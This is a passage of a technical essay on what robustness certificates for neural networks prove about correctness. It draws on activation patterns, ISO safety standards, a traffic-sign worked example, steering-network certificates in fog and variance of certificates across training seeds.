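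One substitute for ground truth defines regions of inputs by the network's internal state. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. For each digit, the method lists the ReLUs that are on for at least 99% of that digit's training images and those that are on for at most 1%. These two lists form the digit's activation pattern. An input follows the pattern if every ReLU in the first list is on and every ReLU in the second is off. The verifier then searches for an input that follows the pattern but that the network labels as a different digit.

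For the digit 1, the verifier proved that no such input exists anywhere in the input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), although many of them are far from any training image.

The 99% threshold can be changed. Adding up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the ten digits shows the effect:

| Threshold | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases where an image follows another digit's pattern |
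|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

A lower threshold puts more ReLUs on the lists, so fewer images follow the pattern, but almost none of the images that follow it have the wrong label. With the threshold at 100%, verification failed for the digit 1.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. On MNIST, they took seven inputs for which the network was known not to be robust. For six of them, they proved that the label stays the same for every image within a radius of 0.3 that follows the pattern. On CIFAR-10, they did the same for three of seven inputs at a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual one, but checked each against only one wrong class. The larger ball has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, because each image has 3,072 values, but the proof covers only the part of the ball where the pattern holds, which could be very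 small.

Inputs with the same activation pattern can have different true labels. In the earlier braking example, suppose the network has a single ReLU that is on at distances above 27 m, and outputs "do not brake" whenever the ReLU is on. All the training examples labelled "do not brake" lie at 30 m or more, so the ReLU is on for all of them, and "on" becomes the pattern for that class. A verifier can prove that every input with this pattern gets the output "do not brake", but these inputs include distances between 27 m and 30 m, where the car should brake. Although the pattern was chosen using correctly labelled data, the network's own boundary determines which inputs have it.

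Geng and colleagues suggest that their verified pattern serves, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The pattern defines what this particular network classifies as a 1, and a differently trained network would have a different pattern. They also show an image labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1, and argue that the label may be wrong, since the image looks like a 1 to people too. They may well be right, but a person has to look at the image to decide, because the pattern comes from the network and so cannot show whether the network or the label is wrong.

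### Limits measured on people

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses human performance as the standard for machine vision. It bases its requirements on experiments that measure how much an image can be altered before people's answers change. The network should keep its answer up to that limit and may change it past that point. People's answers serve as the ground truth for the altered images, for which a dataset has no labels.

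This addresses truth proximity directly, because the limit comes from evidence about the right answer and not from the network or from distances between samples. How much a few tests can establish depends on the type of alteration. Blur, for example, varies mainly in strength. If people still recognise a sign at one level of blur, they can almost certainly recognise it at lower levels, so a few tests cover a whole range. A ball around an image extends in thousands of directions, and people can view only a few of the images in it. As the altered MNIST digits showed, deliberate changes can alter what people see even when random noise of the same size would not. A limit measured with one type of alteration therefore does not justify a ball of the same size.

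A limit based on average human performance can also be wrong for individual photographs. If people keep their answer for 95% of photographs at some strength of blur, and this strength becomes the limit for all photographs, the network must keep its answer on the other 5% even though people do not keep theirs. A separate limit for each photograph would avoid this, but a new photograph taken on the road has no such limit.

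Human performance may also be too weak a standard. If people cannot see a pedestrian in dark clothes in a night-time image, a standard based on what people see does not require the network to detect the pedestrian. The car still has to avoid a collision, perhaps with the help of radar or a thermal camera.

### Properties that cover part of the answer

Sometimes people can state a property of the right answer without knowing the whole answer. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software wrote nine such properties for its networks. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of Property 3, under which the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own. Nobody had to label any situations to write this rule. But a network that always advises a strong left turn would satisfy it, so proving Property 3 does not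 show that the advised turn is a good one.

Monotonicity is more powerful because it can extend a single label over a large region. If a car should brake at a certain distance and speed, it should also brake when it is closer or faster. Suppose "brake" is known to be correct at 30 m and 20 m/s, the network outputs "brake" there, and its outputs are monotone in the same way. Then the network is correct at every distance up to 30 m combined with every speed of at least 20 m/s, because monotonicity keeps both the correct answer and the network's output at "brake" throughout that region. On a grid of distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, this label covers a sixth of all states.

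Monotonicity proves much less without the label. The network that brakes below 27 m is also monotone, but it is wrong from 27 m to 30 m. An incorrect label would cause more errors here than in a small ball, because it would apply to the whole region.

Physical limits can reveal errors without any labels. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle gets 1 m closer between consecutive images from a camera that takes 20 images per second. If a network's distance estimate falls by 10 m between two images, the errors of the two estimates differ by 9 m, so at least one of them is wrong by 4.5 m or more. Wrong estimates can still pass this test. If every estimate is 5 m too long, the estimates fall by exactly 1 m per image, as they should.

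Rules like these are simple to write when the inputs are measured quantities, because "directly ahead" is then a range of angles. Even here, the translation into numbers can go wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0. Specifications usually allow every value in between to keep the calculation manageable, so a verifier may report a violation at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer. The problem is much greater for camera images, because someone must again define which images show a pedestrian ahead.

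### Whether a substitute only moves the problem

Logically, all these methods only move the problem from the network to the stand-in. Like a robustness certificate, a proof that f agrees with s does not involve c, so verification cannot reduce b.

But moving the problem is worthwhile if b is easier to establish than the network's own error. That depends on whether one can check the stand-in without relying on the network under test:

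| Stand-in | Assumption that remains | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric drawing | Real images differ from the drawing by a limited number of pixels | Photograph the object from measured positions |
| Learned generator | It can produce every image that the camera could record | Compare it with new camera images from measured positions |
| Second network | It detects what the requirement is about | Test it on newly labelled images |
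| Activation pattern | All inputs with the pattern have the same right answer | Ask people to label such inputs |
| Human limits | The results hold for other images and other people | Repeat the experiment with new images and people |
| Partial property | The property is true in the real world | Derive it from physics or compare it with recorded events |

Moving the problem from the network to the image generator is most justified for the geometric drawing, because checking whether a drawn sign lines up with a photographed one is much easier than judging a network's estimate for every possible image. The measured difference is included directly in the error bound, and engineers can reuse the generator for any network that has to locate the same sign. The comparison covers only a sample of photographs, so the final result combines a proof with a statistical estimate.

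Activation patterns are the weakest substitute. The check in the table is possible, but it amounts to testing the network on labelled data. Verifying a pattern does not reduce the number of labels needed. The learned generator is in between. One could compare it with a real camera, but Akinwande and colleagues leave this to future work.

Checking a substitute model against new data can also show when it no longer fits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) models a vision network by how often it mistakes one state for another. The method estimates a range for each of these frequencies from data, then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run for any frequencies within the ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, the method uses new data to estimate the probability that the frequencies there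 still lie within the old ranges. With probability at least 1 − γ, the new environment fits the model, and if it does, each run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. In tests on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones.

Checking a model's assumptions about a network's accuracy can take thousands of images. Suppose the model assumes that the network estimates a certain position correctly between 90% and 95% of the time, and in the new environment it is right on 186 of 200 images, or 93%. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies in the assumed range is about 83%. With the same result at each of ten positions and independent data for each, the probability that all ten rates lie in their ranges is only about 16%. With 2,000 images per position and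 the same share correct, the probability for all ten rises above 99%. Someone has to measure the true position for each image with a separate instrument, such as a laser rangefinder.

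## What a certificate can support in a safety argument for a driving system

A carmaker that wants to use a neural network has to argue that the car is safe enough with it. Engineers call the written argument a safety case or an assurance argument. It divides a broad claim about the car into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) argues that one has to express a robustness requirement as a specific claim before judging the evidence for it. The claim has to state which behaviour is acceptable. For a certificate, "acceptable" could mean that the output stays the same or that it is right.

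### Four claims

Engineers could cite a certificate for a camera image x as evidence for four different claims. The broadest is about the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as particular road types, speeds and weather.

| Claim | Statement | Evidence needed beyond the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball | A certificate for the network that the car will use |
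| Label match | In addition, f(x) = y | A recorded label and one comparison |
| Right in the region | f(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in the ball that a real scene could produce | Evidence that the label is right and that the right answer is the same throughout the ball |
| Right in the domain | f(x′) = c(x′) for every input that the operational design domain can produce | A definition of the domain, regions that provably contain all its inputs, and evidence that the network is right in each region |

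A claim lower in the table usually implies those above it, but not always. For example, if the recorded label is wrong, a network that gives the correct output throughout the region will not match that label.

The largest step in the safety argument is from the certified regions to the whole domain. Each certificate covers only a ball of inputs around one test image, and however many certificates there are, they prove nothing about the inputs outside these balls. Test drives provide evidence about those inputs, but they support only a claim about how often the network is wrong, which is weaker than the claim that it is always right.

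### One traffic sign

Suppose a network classifies 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images of speed limit signs as 30 km/h or 80 km/h. Other software has already cropped each camera image so that the sign fills the frame. The image x shows dark digits on a white background, and the L-infinity radius is 2/255, or about 0.008.

The claim is that the network outputs the speed limit shown on the actual sign for every image that is within 0.008 of x and that a clean, undamaged 30 or 80 sign could produce in daylight.

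At x, the network's score is 6.1 for "30" and 2.4 for "80", a margin of 3.7. To produce the certificate, a verifier uses bound propagation to prove that the margin is at least 1.3 throughout the ball around x, so the network outputs "30" for every image in the ball.

The label check only compares the network's output for x with the dataset's label, and both are "30". To find out whether the label is right, someone has to look beyond the small crop, for instance at the full camera image or the road authority's record of the sign.

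The argument that the true sign cannot change within the ball does not involve the network. An 8 has dark strokes on its left side where a 3 has white gaps. Let G be the small block of pixels that covers these gaps. Suppose engineers have studied the official sign design, the camera and photographs of real signs, and established that every image of an 80 sign under the stated conditions has at least one pixel in G with a brightness of 0.45 or less. In x, every pixel in G has a brightness of at least 0.70. No pixel changes by more than 0.008 within the ball, so every pixel in G stays above 0.69. Therefore no image in the ball can come from an 80 sign.

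This gives a lower limit on how much x must change before its true class changes, which distances between sample images could not provide. Any image of an 80 sign differs from x by at least 0.25 in some pixel, about 32 times the radius. Together with the correct label for x and the certificate, this limit proves that the network is correct throughout the region.

The result is only as reliable as the figure of 0.45. Glare or snow can hide strokes of an 8, which could bring an image of an 80 sign into the ball, where the certificate guarantees the answer "30". Reading a 30 sign as 80 would be more dangerous, so the argument for a ball around an image of an 80 sign would have to show that it contains no images of 30 signs with dirt or stickers in the gaps of the 3.

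The argument can also fail for a distant sign. If the sign is 15 pixels across in the camera image, the gaps blur into the strokes, and the darkest pixel in G might have a brightness of 0.455. A change of 0.008 can lower that to 0.447, which an 80 sign could also produce. The certificate and the label may be as good as before, but the evidence now supports only the claim that the network's output matches the label.

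### One checked answer for infinitely many images

When both premises have independent support, which here took one label and one argument about signs, a certificate extends one checked answer to every image in the ball. If pixel values can be any real number, the ball contains infinitely many images. Even if each pixel has only 256 brightness levels and can change by at most two levels in either direction, the ball can contain more than 10⁷¹⁵ images. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them, and random tests easily miss the rare images that an attacker would look for.

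The argument about signs also applies, under the same conditions, to every other image of a 30 sign in which all pixels of G are brighter than 0.45 + 0.008 = 0.458. Engineers can use a computer to check the brightness in thousands of labelled images, then run the verifier on those that qualify.

The rule about G is itself a crude sign reader, but it cannot replace the network. It gives no answer for blurred signs, and it works only because there are two classes and another program has centred the sign. With more speed limits, each pair that the network could confuse would need its own argument. Evidence about the right answer over a region always partly solves the network's task, so it is easiest to find for the easiest images.

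### Robustness and correctness in the ISO documents

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), *Methodology for the use of formal methods*, is a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for proofs about neural networks. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, which corresponds to the claim of constant output. Its example of a local robustness property adds a label. The example starts from an image that the network has correctly classified as a car and requires the answer "car" for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such guarantees do not extend to other samples in the dataset, which the standard lists as a drawback.

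ISO/IEC 24029-2 also requires a developer who uses a stability criterion to have prior information about the expected output, perhaps from a simulation. The criterion suits regions "where the expected answer is known to be similar". This assumption is close to truth proximity, and the developer has to supply it. The standard's introduction is less precise, describing robustness as maintaining a level of performance and recommending formal analysis to prove it. A proof of stability shows that performance is maintained only if the output at the centre of the region is right and truth proximity holds.

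The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), on statistical methods, distinguishes performance from robustness. Performance is how well a system turns inputs into outputs, which a related quality standard calls "functional correctness". Robustness is the ability to maintain that performance, and the draft treats assessing robustness as a separate task from analysing performance. In one of its methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold under unusual conditions. With a threshold of two percentage points, a system that reads 60% of road signs correctly in clear weather and 59% in rain would pass.

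For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety terms. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes ISO/IEC 22989's definition of robustness as maintaining, under any circumstances, the level of performance that the developers intended. A certificate does not measure this level. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate annexes on safety-related properties and on performance metrics. ISO says engineers can use these properties to construct a claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk. On this account, robustness is one part of the argument, and correctness needs separate evidence.

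The specification does not prescribe how much evidence is enough. According to its introduction, uses of AI differ too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so it offers principles for an argument specific to each project. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving safety requirements from several sources, including the system's function, a definition of its input space, and weaknesses found in operation. None of these comes from the network's own output. The August 2024 draft includes an example argument that supports its assumptions, inferences and evidence at separate points. In the traffic-sign argument, the limit of 0.45 is an assumption, the step from the premises to correctness is an inference, and the verifier's result is evidence. A flaw in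 any of them would undermine the conclusion.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, applied the specification to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. They list statistical performance tests for such systems separately from robustness tests, which add noise or other disturbances to the inputs. They also write that most machine learning models are too opaque for formal methods to determine whether they meet their safety requirements. This claim is too broad for the small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance, but mostly right for networks that process camera images.

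A network that is right throughout its domain does not make a car safe, since the brakes or the planning software may fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may require a human to take over. ISO is replacing the specification. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and registered the first part of a new series in October.

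### Steering in conditions nobody drove

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used certificates for networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. The car drove at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h) on a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks were small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs.

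At regular points along each road, the simulator produced a clear image and an image of each bad condition from exactly the same camera position. Ghalan and colleagues then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_bad − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the fog or darkness has its full strength, so s is the only unknown at each position. The verifier divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used bound propagation to bound how far the steering could move from the network's own steering on the clear image. It then averaged this deviation over the whole road, using the worst value of s at each position, and certified the network if the average stayed within a tolerance.

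The tolerance comes from the geometry of the lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. A constant steering error uses up this room in 1.85 seconds if it equals 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle of 70°, or about 0.84°. Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives and kept the value for the arterial. They also drove three laps in each full-strength condition:

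| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear only | certified, stayed in lane | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane |
| Highway, trained on all four | certified, stayed in lane | certified, stayed in lane | certified, stayed in lane |
| Arterial, trained on clear only | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane |
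| Arterial, trained on all four | not certified, stayed in lane | not certified, stayed in lane | certified, stayed in lane |

The proof compares each output with the network's output on the clear image, without assuming that either steering angle is correct. Ghalan and colleagues describe the clear-image output as "a reference and not ground truth". They mark the certificates for clear conditions as vacuous because these compare the network with itself. A network that always steered straight ahead would pass in every condition but leave the lane at the first bend. Evidence that the steering works in clear conditions comes from the laps.

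The proof therefore supports only a numerical version of the constant-output claim, averaged over a road. Averaging makes it weaker than a certificate for each image. On the arterial, the average covers 133 positions about 1.6 seconds apart. Suppose fog shifted the steering by five times the tolerance at 13 positions in a row and had no effect elsewhere. The average shift would be about half the tolerance, so the network would pass. Yet by the study's own formula, an error of that size would take the car to the edge of its lane in less than a second, and the error would last about 20 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues had a good reason for averaging, since judging by the single worst image rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over a few seconds might have caught the sustained error without rejecting those networks.

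On the arterial, Ghalan and colleagues' network trained on clear conditions left the lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Yet with these effects at full strength, its average deviation was only 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. The researchers attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, where the deviation reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. But the laps used full strength, so a deviation at some other strength cannot by itself explain why the car left the lane. The average may have hidden large errors on part of the road.

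The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane. In clear conditions, the arterial network trained on all four conditions was already up to 1.30 of the available 2.19 feet off centre. In low sun, where it had a certificate, it was up to 2.19 feet off centre.

The study nevertheless has unusually good support for truth proximity. All blends at one position show the same car on the same stretch of road, and at a fixed speed the right steering angle does not depend on the fog. But the study does not check the network's output on the clear image. The steering angles used for training came from a conventional controller that follows the known route, and they could serve as the reference. At each position, the error at any fog strength would then be at most the certified deviation plus the network's error on the clear image. These bounds would support the claim that the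 network is right, within a stated error, on all the blends.

This would improve on testing, because trying every combination of just ten strengths at the 133 positions would take 10¹³³ drives, while the proof took minutes on one graphics processor. The proof would still not cover the operational design domain, which includes other positions on the road, other traffic and real cameras. Only the two ends of each blend come from the simulator, and thinner fog may not look like a half-strength blend. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned a physical formula for fog because the networks reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, even though the images were similar. They present formal verification as one part of a safety case, not a substitute for it.

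### Evidence after retraining

Developers retrain networks often, and each retraining produces a new function f, so a certificate for the old network proves nothing about the new one. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) tested whether networks of the same design, trained on the same data, are about equally robust. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for each network.

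The networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the share of images with a certificate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. For ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of this share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao define robustness by the network's own output at the centre, so these figures are certified rates, not certified accuracy.

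The result for digits is far too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100 images, which would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 percentage points. But Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certification might vary less. They also chose radii at which the share of certified images was falling steeply, so small differences in robustness changed that share a lot. The verifier stopped after five minutes per image, so it may have failed to certify some images only because it ran out of time.

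Le and Cao warn against keeping the network with the most certificates. When they split the images in half, the digit networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For the Mars networks the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, though with only 50 images in each half, chance could account for part of this. Each of the chosen network's certificates is still a proof about one image, but its share of certified images may overestimate the share it would achieve on new images.

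The evidence about the right answer does not depend on the network, so it can survive retraining. For the traffic sign:

| Evidence | Depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The output is constant in the ball | Network, image, radius | Run the verifier again |
| The output matches the label | Network, image, label | Run the network on the image again |
| The label is right | Image, actual sign | Keep |
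| No 80 sign can produce an image in the ball | Sign designs, camera, cropping, radius | Keep, unless the new certificate has a radius too large for the argument |

Developers who have established the right answer over a region can therefore reuse that work for later versions of the network, but each certificate applies to only one version. The standards also expect developers to repeat the assessment of the network when it changes. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, re-validation and re-approval, and ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 requires a new robustness assessment on both the old and the new data for networks that continue to learn in use.

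Replacing the camera leaves the network and its certificates unchanged, but the limit of 0.45 came from measurements with the old camera, so engineers have to establish again that no 80 sign can produce an image in the ball.
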